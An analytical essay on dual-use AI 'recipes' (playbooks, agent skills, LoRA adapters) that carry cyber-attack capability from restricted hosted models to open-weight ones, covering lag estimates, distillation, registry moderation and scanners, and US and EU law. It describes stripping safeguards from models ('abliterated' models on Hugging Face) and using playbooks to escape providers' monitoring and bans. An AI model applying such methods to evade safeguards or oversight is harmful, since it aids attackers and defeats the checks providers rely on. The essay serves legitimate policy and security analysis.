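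*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that sceptics widely cited AISLE's report as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's cyber capabilities. But in the report, Fort describes the results as an upper bound on what the models tested would achieve in a fully autonomous search, and accepts that Mythos is probably extremely capable.

In a later reply to its critics, AISLE said that its complete system found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. That is stronger evidence for the value of a good system. But AISLE uses many models, including Anthropic's, so the result does not show what open-weight models can do alone.

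### The same model with a better procedure

The difference between Vidoc's and Semgrep's results matters more for recipes than either result alone. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs, but when Semgrep gave the same model the whole file, the model named the wrong function in all eight runs.

Semgrep used a simple prompt asking the model to find the vulnerability. Vidoc had the model plan how to divide the file into sections, then assigned each section to a separate agent that could read other files to check a suspicion. Vidoc's procedure fits in a paragraph, and it may explain most of the difference. The firms also used different software and each judged its own results, so the comparison is only suggestive.

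A procedure can also help an open-weight model find new flaws. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the developer of IronCurtain, an open-source framework for running agents, describes building a workflow for discovering vulnerabilities. The developer used it with hosted Claude models and the open-weight GLM-5.1 to reproduce some of the Mythos findings and find previously unknown vulnerabilities. This example supports R Street's argument better than the two that R Street chose.

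None of these tests shows that open models could match Mythos at building exploits. Vidoc did not attempt an exploit, and AISLE only asked models to describe how one might work. Mythos got around a limit on the size of the FreeBSD attack by splitting it into pieces. None of the models AISLE tested proposed this method, though several suggested untested alternatives. A recipe could be especially useful for building exploits, because a model that can't invent a technique may still be able to apply one that a stronger model has described.

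In July 2026, the US and UK governments' AI institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 exploit-building tasks. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* was therefore premature, at least for exploits, in arguing a month earlier that it was too late to keep these abilities from attackers.

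### How far open models lag

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the days since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the overall lag at 93 days on 3 December 2026, counted from when Claude Fable 5.1 reached the score of the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

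Raschka compared only models that the public could use. This would exclude a model released only to selected partners, so the lag behind the strongest models in existence could be longer.

The lag is also longer in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

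A newer result is consistent with a lag of several months. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares the two models on simulated computer networks with stronger defences than the institute used in earlier tests. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, five months before Kimi's weights became public. Neither model completed the hardest network.

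Kimi's weights came out almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as the preview, an open-weight model matched the restricted model on tasks like these within seven months. Glasswing's partners therefore had a useful head start, but it was short for organisations that take months to install a patch.

### What a recipe could do to the lag

A recipe that raises an open-weight model's score makes it equivalent to a more recent closed model. If the recipe adds u points and the best closed models improve by r points a month, then:

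months removed from the lag = u / r

For example, if closed models improve by 3 points a month and a recipe adds 6 points to an open model's score, the open model's lag would shrink by two months, from six and a half to four and a half.

This assumes that the closed models do not use the recipe. If they do, and it adds v points to their scores, the lag shrinks by only (u − v) / r months, or grows if v is greater than u. The first formula is more useful for estimating when a dangerous ability will be available without a provider's safeguards, and the second for comparing attackers who have open models with defenders who have closed ones, provided both sides use the recipe.

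No study has yet measured either effect, because researchers have studied the lag and the recipes separately. When AISI measured the cybersecurity lag in July, it did not try to get the best performance from the open models, and it noted that its set-up probably underestimated them slightly. In one of its tests, a simulated 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked security skills or could not sustain a long plan. A playbook would probably help more with the second problem.

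EvoHunt's results can't be converted into a lag in months either, because that requires scores from a series of closed models released over time, and Wang and colleagues tested only one closed model with playbooks. The security firm Hacktron came closer by running eight models in its own workflow. Its *Open weight models vs frontier models* reports that the open models still found fewer vulnerabilities than the best closed ones, though the gap was narrow. But the comparison does not show how large the gap would have been without the workflow.

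A better study would test the leading closed models of the past year and the best current open ones on the same tasks, with and without the same recipe. Testing ten models on EvoHunt's 371 test cases in both conditions would take 7,420 audits. An audit with GPT-5.4 costs about $2, so at that price the study would cost about $15,000, though newer models might cost more.

Until someone does this, an author can at least test a recipe on the best available open-weight model. If it already works well there, limits on hosted models will not stop attackers from using it. If it helps only the strongest hosted models, their providers can still monitor and ban people who misuse it, but judging by the lag in cybersecurity, an open model able to follow the recipe could appear in about six months.

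### Whether writing a playbook is a kind of distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can also transfer capability out of a hosted model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. In the authorised kind, a company trains a smaller version of its own model, or someone uses an open model whose licence allows it. In the adversarial kind, someone collects a hosted model's outputs, often covertly, to copy its abilities. The Forum warns in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the new model may write code as well as the original but acquire little of its safety training.

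A playbook written by a hosted model can cause a similar problem, since an open-weight model can use it without the hosted model's safeguards. But this is not distillation by the Forum's definition, because nobody trains a model on the playbook. A playbook also transfers much less than distillation, which can copy general abilities such as reasoning, to an extent that depends partly on the number of outputs and the computing power available. A playbook covers one kind of task, and the open model must already be able to carry out the steps.

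Training a LoRA adapter on a hosted model's answers is distillation, even though the resulting file is small. Someone could also run a playbook on a hosted model, save the records and train an open model on them. That training would also be distillation, although the playbook itself would still be only text.

Distillation and work on a playbook can look alike to a provider. In one distillation method the Forum describes, someone shows a strong model another model's reasoning and asks for improvements. A developer improving a playbook might similarly ask a hosted model to criticise a weaker model's audits. The Forum acknowledges that all the methods it describes also have legitimate uses, which makes misuse hard to detect.

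Providers' terms address model training more clearly than the publication of playbooks. The Forum says adversarial distillation often breaks a developer's terms of use or licence. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms prohibited using its services to train such models. A maintainer who asks a hosted model for an audit playbook and publishes it is not training a model. Rules against malicious hacking might apply if the author meant to help criminals, but they would not obviously cover a playbook written for defence.

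Providers could add a rule about publishing playbooks, but it would bind only customers who accepted it. Someone who downloads a playbook and uses it with an open-weight model may have no contract with the provider. A rule would therefore work best in a restricted programme like Glasswing, where the provider knows every partner and could ask them to test a playbook on open-weight models before publishing it.

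## What code hosts and registries allow and remove

Providers can set terms for their own customers, but once someone posts a recipe, the site hosting it decides whether the public can still get it. Hosts have six main ways to control a file, most of which were designed for other problems.

| Measure | How it works | Likely effect on a dual-use recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The host lists what people may not post | Depends on the wording and on enforcement |
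| Scanning | Software checks uploads for dangerous code or instructions | Little, if the file is safe to install |
| Warning labels | Visitors see a notice before they download | Warns the installer, who may be the attacker |
| Gated downloads | Visitors sign in, accept conditions or wait for approval | Slows people down and may record who they are |
| Removal from search | The page stays up, but searches leave it out | Only people with the link are likely to find it |
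| Takedown | The host deletes the file or blocks access to it | Stops new downloads there, but leaves existing copies |

### The Exchange exploit

GitHub's rule on attack code came out of a dispute in 2021. On 2 March that year, Microsoft announced that Chinese hackers were exploiting four flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Other groups soon began exploiting them too, and attackers broke into at least 30,000 servers in the United States. On 10 March the security researcher Nguyen Jang posted a demonstration exploit on GitHub that combined two of the flaws. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took it down within hours, according to Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github*.

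GitHub told Vice that it acted because attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Jang accepted the decision and said the post was a warning to people who had not yet patched their servers. The code did not run as posted, but three researchers said it worked after some adjustments.

Other researchers were angrier. They pointed out that Microsoft had already released a patch, and some accused GitHub of a double standard because it had left up exploits for patched flaws in other companies' products. The security firm Malwarebytes, in *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021), had some sympathy with Microsoft because tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched, but it expected the code to resurface elsewhere. Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit for critical Microsoft Exchange* (2021) reports that the code was still available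 on GitLab, a competing code host.

The security firm Praetorian had also published a method that attackers could use to reconstruct the flaws by comparing Exchange before and after the patch. But most researchers who published such material left out some of the steps.

### GitHub's rule

Seven weeks after the removal, Hanley, GitHub's chief security officer, asked for comments on a new policy. *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (Hanley, 2021) distinguished "actively harmful content", which GitHub would ban, from code that researchers post for study. SC Media's *Researchers sound the alarm after GitHub floats stricter policies* reported that many researchers thought the draft was stricter than the old policy.

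GitHub revised the draft and adopted it on 4 June. *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (GitHub, 2021) explains that people could have read the earlier wording as hostile to dual-use projects, so the new policy explicitly permits them. GitHub also promised to assume that these projects' authors mean well.

GitHub bans using its site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as delivering malware to victims or controlling hijacked computers. It allows dual-use content for research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits. If abuse of such content becomes very widespread, GitHub may restrict a particular copy to disrupt an attack that is using the site to distribute it, usually by requiring visitors to sign in to see the file. It fully removes content only as a last resort, keeps restrictions temporary where feasible,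 and lets authors appeal. GitHub says it does not aim to purge any dual-use content from the site permanently.

Under this wording, GitHub would have had trouble justifying its removal of Jang's exploit. Attackers were exploiting the flaws, but GitHub did not claim in its statement that they were using its site to distribute the code.

An audit playbook is even less likely to meet GitHub's condition for a restriction, because an attacker can download it once and run it privately for months without any attack passing through GitHub's site. GitHub recommends, but does not require, that potentially harmful research include a disclaimer and a contact address.

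GitHub treats npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, differently because it regards npm as a place to install and run code, not to do research. A skill registry has much the same purpose, so the same reasoning would support stricter rules there than on GitHub. That distinction is difficult to apply because most skill registries point to files on GitHub, and an agent can install a skill from the registry or from GitHub.

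### Harmful skills in two registries

In *HarmfulSkillBench* (April 2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues counted the public skills that people could use to harm others. They collected 98,440 skills from two registries, ClawHub and Skills.Rest, and called a skill harmful if its intended use broke AI companies' usage policies. They used Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies to draw up 21 categories, including cyberattacks, fraud and unsupervised medical advice.

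Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-Mini this list along with each skill's name, description and section headings. The model scored each skill's risk in every category from 0 to 1, three times. The researchers averaged the three scores for each category and took the highest average as the skill's overall score. They classified the 4,858 skills that scored above 0.60, or 4.93% of the total, as harmful.

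Two people checked the method on 500 skills that had scored at least 0.50. They judged 74% of the skills that the model flagged at the chosen threshold to be harmful. If that rate held for the whole collection, about 3,600 skills, or 3.7%, would be harmful. But the sample had equal numbers of skills from each band of scores, which the registries do not, and nobody checked the skills that scored below 0.50.

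The definition is also broad. Of the 4,858 skills, 1,683 are in fields such as medicine, law and finance, where the policies allow AI assistance if a qualified person reviews it and users know that AI was involved. One of these, a professionally written skill, estimates intensive-care patients' risk of death. The researchers counted it because it does not require a clinician to check the result.

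Cyberattacks are the largest category, with 1,134 skills, or 1.2% of those collected. One of these skills gives step-by-step commands for cracking passwords and trying them on other people's accounts. A red team might use the same commands with a client's permission. Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether any of the skills made attackers more successful, so the count is not evidence for or against marginal uplift.

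On ClawHub, 8.84% of skills were harmful, compared with 3.49% on Skills.Rest, although both registries say they screen what people post. The difference comes mainly from fraud, privacy violations and abuse of online platforms. The shares for cyberattacks were almost the same, at 1.1% on ClawHub and 1.2% on Skills.Rest.

The median harmful skill on ClawHub had 261 downloads, compared with 229 for other skills; the other registry, Skills.Rest, has no download figures. Banning the most active authors would remove only some of the harmful skills. On ClawHub, the top 1% of harmful-skill authors (about 16 accounts) had posted 11% of the harmful skills. On Skills.Rest, the top 1% (about 10 accounts) had posted 18%.

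Jiang and colleagues reported their findings to the registries, which removed some of the skills. They also tested six AI models, which refused harmful requests less often when a relevant skill was already installed. They share their collection of 200 harmful skills, without the scripts, only with researchers whose requests they approve.

### A label on almost a third of ClawHub

A second study of ClawHub, with data from the same month, found a much larger share of risky skills. Hu, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Red Skills or Blue Skills?*, collected 26,502 skills, more than 30% of which the registry's own checks had labelled suspicious or malicious.

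The two studies measured different things. Jiang and colleagues asked whether a skill's purpose was harmful, while many of ClawHub's labels are about what a skill might do on the user's own computer, such as running commands or sending data to another service. Hu and colleagues found that many of the authors with the most risky skills were companies whose products did complicated things and that showed no apparent bad intent.

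A label this common does little to help users choose a skill. It is also often vague, since only about 600 of more than 9,000 suspicious skills had a label for a specific kind of risk.

Hu and colleagues also tried to predict the labels from what an author submits, which would let a registry check a skill before listing it. Their best simple classifier correctly labeled 72.6% of a test set in which half the skills were suspicious. If 30% of new submissions were suspicious and the error rates stayed the same, nearly half of its warnings would be false.

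### Why scanners pass dual-use recipes

Registries scan skills mainly to protect the people who install them. Jiang and colleagues note that ClawHub scans for malicious web addresses, hidden instructions and known malware, but does not check whether a skill's stated purpose breaks a usage policy. A dual-use playbook can pass because it is safe for the attacker to install.

Scanners also disagree about the dangers they do look for. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation, whose project runs ClawHub, and for Nvidia, which makes one of the scanners.

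| Scanner | What it looks for | Share of skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Known malware and disreputable web addresses, using about 70 outside services | 7.75% |
| Static analysis | Risky patterns in text and code, such as exposed passwords | 6.57% |
| Nvidia's SkillSpector | Instructions and permissions that could lead an agent to act unsafely | 48.71% |

At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, just over half of the total, but 82% of those were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. If the scanners had flagged skills independently, all three would have flagged about 0.25%, so the overlap was better than chance. It was still very low compared with the 6.57% that was possible given how few skills static analysis flagged.

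Koc and colleagues conclude that registries need several kinds of scanner because each examines a different source of danger. The argument is sound, but one of their examples is weak. They emphasise that SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150. But only 14 of the 206 had a SkillSpector result, and SkillSpector flagged all 14.

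A language model, usually GPT-5.5, gives ClawHub's final verdict based on the scanners' results and information about the skill and where it came from. This review can cover harm to other people. For example, it classified a browser-automation skill as malicious because the skill promoted ways around CAPTCHAs and other bot defences. Koc and colleagues compare this to how antivirus companies treat unwanted programs that are not malware.

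That skill's purpose was explicit. An audit playbook would be harder to judge by reading, but a registry could test how much it helps. Testing an EvoHunt playbook on one small model would cost about $594, as calculated earlier. At that price, testing the 283 ClawHub skills that Jiang and colleagues classed as useful for cyberattacks would cost about $168,000. A large registry might be able to afford this, but it would need suitable test cases for each kind of attack and have to repeat the tests as models improved.

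### What Hugging Face prohibits

Hugging Face's written rule is stricter than GitHub's. Its content policy bans "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to a May 2026 copy in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The policy also bans content meant to transmit or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas adds that Hugging Face can moderate files outside the listed categories case by case.

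Hugging Face also has milder measures. Authors can require visitors to accept conditions before downloading a file, and the company may "unrank" content (ConductAtlas, *Hugging Face may unrank Content*), which presumably makes it harder to find.

Anyone can report a repository, but the report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. The author can then reply, and other people can check the complaint. A public report is a poor way to flag a dangerous recipe, because anyone who reads the complaint learns that the file works. Reporting publicly could also distress someone who has found an adapter that depicts them.

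### The dispute over "designed"

In the AI publication *Transformer*, Stokel-Walker (2026) examined how Hugging Face applies its policy. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could...* reports that in July the site held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the model's safeguards. Most are complete models rather than recipes, but the same policy covers adapters and text files.

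In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated version by the same author was still available in November to anyone who accepted its conditions. So were models that other people openly advertised for attacks. The creators of one said they had tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

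The disagreement is partly about the word "designed". Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing safeguards, argues that removing them only makes a model answer questions and does not give it a harmful purpose. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering finished models to everyone. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how the removal works, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

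Weidmann is right that a model without safeguards has many uses, including security work that ordinary models refuse. But his argument does not justify advertising a model for writing ransomware. Hugging Face could remove models advertised this way under its existing policy without deciding what to do about the other 6,500.

A rule about design is also hard to enforce, because the easiest evidence of an author's purpose is the author's own description. Authors can avoid the rule by giving a file a blander name, which doesn't change how well it works. The problem is worse for text recipes, since an author can describe a procedure for breaking into a network as a procedure for testing one. To judge recipes by their effects, a host would have to measure their uplift.

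### GPT-4chan and the question of ownership

Hugging Face faced an early version of this problem in June 2022 with GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, had trained an open language model on several years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which was notorious for racism. He let bots running the model post on the board, then published it on Hugging Face. After other researchers protested, the company first restricted access and then blocked downloads. Copies remained available elsewhere, including on the Internet Archive.

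Public anger is an unreliable guide to which files a host should remove. GPT-4chan was offensive, as anyone could see by reading a few of its replies, but it was not much use for breaking into computers. The recipes that might most help an attacker are harder to recognise.

Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, and Stokel-Walker argues that this makes Hugging Face's enforcement more important. The purchase could also create a conflict of interest like the one GitHub faced in 2021. If someone posted a recipe for exploiting Nvidia's software, Hugging Face would have to decide whether to remove it, and security researchers would have reason to doubt that the decision was impartial.

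### What a takedown achieves

Copies of Jang's exploit and of GPT-4chan remained available after the originals were removed. The largest example involves image adapters on Civitai, which announced in May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, that it would ban models of real people. It gave uploaders short notice before removing the files. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and reposted them on Hugging Face.

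Even so, the archive seems to have been incomplete. Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 "Celebrity" models on Civitai, so the 5,000 on Hugging Face are about one in seven. The loss was probably smaller than this suggests, because people may have saved the most popular models first or posted others elsewhere. Civitai's notice also gave them time to copy models. A host could avoid this by blocking public downloads on the day of the announcement and letting only the original uploaders retrieve their files.

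Better evidence on whether disruption reduces use comes from websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. In December 2018 the FBI shut down a group of these sites and made arrests. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) found that attacks then fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Competing services still existed, so many customers evidently did not switch straight away. Closing a single site had a shorter effect.

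When an attack website closes, its customers lose the ability to attack, but someone who has downloaded a recipe can keep using it. Taking down a recipe therefore affects only people who do not have it yet. It will have the most effect soon after publication, before many people have copied it, and on casual users who would not search several sites for a replacement.

Removal from search may also matter more for skills than for other files, because agents search for skills themselves. In a test mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 passed fewer tasks when it had to find the right skills among 34,000 than when it received them directly. An agent searching the catalogue will not find a skill that is missing from it, although a user with the link can still install the skill by hand.

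Hosts could measure these effects with records they already keep. For example, GitHub could require visitors to sign in for a randomly chosen half of its most powerful attack recipes, then compare downloads and new copies on its site between the two halves over the next few months. A fall in downloads would not prove that attacks fell, since the people who gave up might have been students or maintainers.

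For an audit playbook, that loss of legitimate users is a strong reason to prefer a temporary gate to a takedown. An organised attacker probably copied the playbook on the first day, while a volunteer maintainer may hear about it months later and find a dead link. Removing an adapter that makes sexual images of a real person doesn't deprive any legitimate users. Copies may survive, but fewer people will be able to find one and use it against her.

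## What the law says about publishing a recipe

Most dual-use recipes are lawful to publish, though hosts can still remove them. The main US and EU rules on AI and exports apply to models or to unpublished technology, and criminal liability mostly depends on whether the author meant to help a criminal. In 2026 the United Kingdom created offences that apply to certain AI tools and written guides themselves, but these offences all concern sexual images.

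How these laws apply depends partly on the kind of file:

| Law | Text playbook | Skill with scripts | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Information, normally exempt once published | Information and software, normally exempt once published | Probably treated the same way |
| US free speech law | Strong claim to be speech | Strong claim for the text, weaker for the scripts | Weakest claim, because people cannot read it |
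| EU AI Act | Not a model | Not a model | A change to a model, nearly always too small to create duties |
| UK offences on child abuse images, if someone made the file for that purpose | Guidance, and possibly a tool | Guidance and a tool | A tool |

Courts have rarely ruled on playbooks or adapters, so several of these entries are inferences from how the law treats similar files.

### Published files and US export controls

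The US Commerce Department's export regulations restrict the transfer of certain goods, software and technical information to people in other countries. They do not apply to most published information and software. A file counts as published if anyone can get it and the author places no restriction on passing it on. The author of a playbook posted openly on GitHub therefore normally needs no export licence, even if people abroad download it.

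The regulations have exceptions to this exclusion. Commerce kept control of some published encryption software, and in 2020 it began to control gun files posted online in a format ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. It could try to write a similar exception for attack recipes, but text written for people is harder to single out than a file made for one kind of machine.

The exclusion also favours open publication over staged release. If an author sends a playbook to a dozen vetted researchers and forbids them to share it, the playbook is not published, and the export regulations may apply to the researchers who are abroad. They may also apply to foreign researchers in the United States, because the regulations treat giving someone controlled technology as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Most technology can be exported to most countries without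 a licence, but since 2022 the regulations have covered some software and technology for breaking into computers, with exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities. An author may therefore need legal advice for a staged release but not for full publication.

The Biden administration tried to control model weights directly with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted weights that anyone could download. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, while the export-control analyst Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the administration is "not enforcing" the earlier controls on models. Either way, the rule does not stop anyone from posting an adapter, and even if enforced, it would have exempted a public one.

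### The June 2026 actions against frontier models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their most advanced models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* gives the window as 30 days before release. The order also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted by the Center for American Progress.

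Ten days later, Commerce ordered Anthropic to get US approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at scale, so the order shut down both models worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for using that power.

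About two weeks after the order, Commerce dropped the licence requirement for a list of trusted partners (Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Both models were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), which describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

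Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular exporter that it now needs a licence. Such letters usually concern specific customers who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction, according to the legal site Just Security, which calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The Harvard essay argues that export law fits hosted models poorly. Until a user asks a question, the answer does not exist and the user has only potential access to it. Commerce's export bureau has said that potential access does not count as releasing technology.

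Neither the framework nor the letter applies to someone who posts a recipe. According to a description that the Center for American Progress quotes, the framework concerns "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. A playbook or small adapter is not such a model. The letter bound one company, and it worked because that company could switch off access. Someone who publishes a playbook cannot switch off access in the same way, and the regulations on which the letter relied do not normally cover a public playbook.

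Such an order can still affect people who use recipes, because a recipe is useless without a model that can follow it. Those who lose access to one model could move their recipe to an open-weight model, which the order to Anthropic did not cover.

An author's legal position would be less certain if the letter arrived before publication. Commerce has shown that it will interpret its powers broadly, and the exclusion does not yet cover an unpublished file. But blocking publication of a text raises a constitutional problem that is less obvious when the government restricts access to a commercial service.

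### When code counts as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts have disagreed about how far it protects computer code, which can both convey ideas to a reader and make a machine do something.

The best-known case is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the 1990s US export rules classed encryption software as a weapon, and the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the licensing system gave officials too much freedom to block speech in advance.

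The *Bernstein* ruling, which people often cite as having settled that code is speech, has no binding force. The court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government loosened its encryption rules before a rehearing took place.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court in New York accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it conveyed. They contrasted code with a blueprint or a cooking recipe, which produces nothing until a person understands it and acts on it.

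AI agents weaken that contrast, because an agent can carry out a playbook that its user has never read. A court could therefore treat the playbook as partly functional, like the DVD program, even though it is in plain English. But people can still read the playbook and learn from it, and a rule that removed protection from any text an agent can follow would remove it from most textbooks.

### The latest gun-file ruling

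The leading recent case concerns Defense Distributed, a company that publishes files for printing a single-shot plastic pistol. The police cannot trace the pistol because it has no serial number. The law journal article *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains that in 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers "digital instructions" as well as computer code, so it is a closer parallel to recipes than a law on software alone.

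On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against the company in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Krause (2026) wrote for the court that the case "treads fresh ground" on how the Constitution protects code. The court held that code can be protected speech, but that the company had not given enough facts to show its own files were expressive (Bloomberg Law, *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation*, 2026).

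The Third Circuit requires evidence of expression before it will treat code as speech. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* points out that this is narrower than a ruling that gun files have no protection. The dispute is about when a court should consider what a file does. Defense Distributed says other appeals courts treat code as speech first and consider its function later, when they decide whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it.

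In April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" (*Petition and Appendix*, 2026). If the justices decline to hear the case, the ruling will stand in the Third Circuit but won't bind courts elsewhere.

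Under the Third Circuit's test, someone who publishes a playbook could point to hundreds of lines of explanation that people read. The publisher of a skill could do the same with its instructions but might have to defend each script separately. A LoRA adapter would be the hardest to defend, because a reader learns nothing from its numbers. Its publisher could argue that researchers study weights to learn how models work, but that argument would be hard to make for an adapter posted only for people to run.

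The government may be able to regulate a file even if it counts as speech. It would have to justify the restriction, and evidence that the recipe greatly increases attackers' success would help.

### Instructions meant to aid a crime

The First Amendment protects most discussion of crime. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so. A technical manual rarely urges anyone to act immediately, so it would nearly always be protected under this test. But courts do not apply the test to people who knowingly help with a particular crime, even if they help only by giving instructions.

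The furthest application of that principle was in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A man had murdered three people after following a published manual for contract killers, and the victims' families sued the publisher. For the purposes of the case, the publisher conceded that it had intended to help criminals. A federal appeals court allowed the suit to go ahead, and the publisher later settled. Without that concession, the families would have had to prove the publisher's intent, which is much harder when a book also has innocent readers.

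Since 1999, a narrow federal law has made it a crime to distribute information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intention that someone use it in a violent federal crime, or to give that information to a person while knowing that they plan such a crime. The law doesn't cover a recipe for finding software flaws, so prosecutors would have to use general laws against conspiracy and helping others commit crimes.

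These laws would apply to someone who writes a ransomware skill for a gang, but they would be very unlikely to apply to Trail of Bits or SpecterOps, which publish for defenders and say so. A firm may know that some of its thousands of readers are criminals without intending to help them.

Because the test is about intent, it hardly matters how much a playbook adds to what attackers can already do. Someone who gives a gang a useless playbook may be guilty of conspiracy, even though a careless author can lawfully publish one that greatly helps attackers. Prosecutors often have to prove intent from the author's own words, so they have the same difficulty as Hugging Face does with the word "designed".

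### Small changes to a model under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document them and have a copyright policy, among other duties. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

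Someone who fine-tunes another company's model could also become a provider. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances, and that the new provider's duties are then limited to the modification.

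People who fine-tune a model often do not know how much computing power its developer used. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that in that case they can use a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable models) and a third of 10²³ for others.

A rough calculation shows how far a typical adapter falls below the lower threshold. A common estimate of the computing used in training is:

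C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights the model uses at a time, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Ge's adapters for the invented notations used a base model with about 3 billion active weights and 20,000 training examples. If each example had 2,000 tokens and was used once, training took about 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁷), or 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. The threshold of 3.3 × 10²² is more than 40,000 times higher.

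A text playbook or a skill, with or without scripts, does not change the model's weights, so it is not a modification. Someone who combined a recipe with a model and offered the result as a product could be the provider of an AI system, a separate category with its own duties, but posting the recipe alone does not make someone a provider.

The Act also has exemptions for open-source releases. A provider who publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence can skip much of the technical documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Another exemption covers open-source AI systems, except those that are high-risk, banned or subject to the Act's transparency rules. Most people who publish recipes have no duties under the Act, so they need neither exemption.

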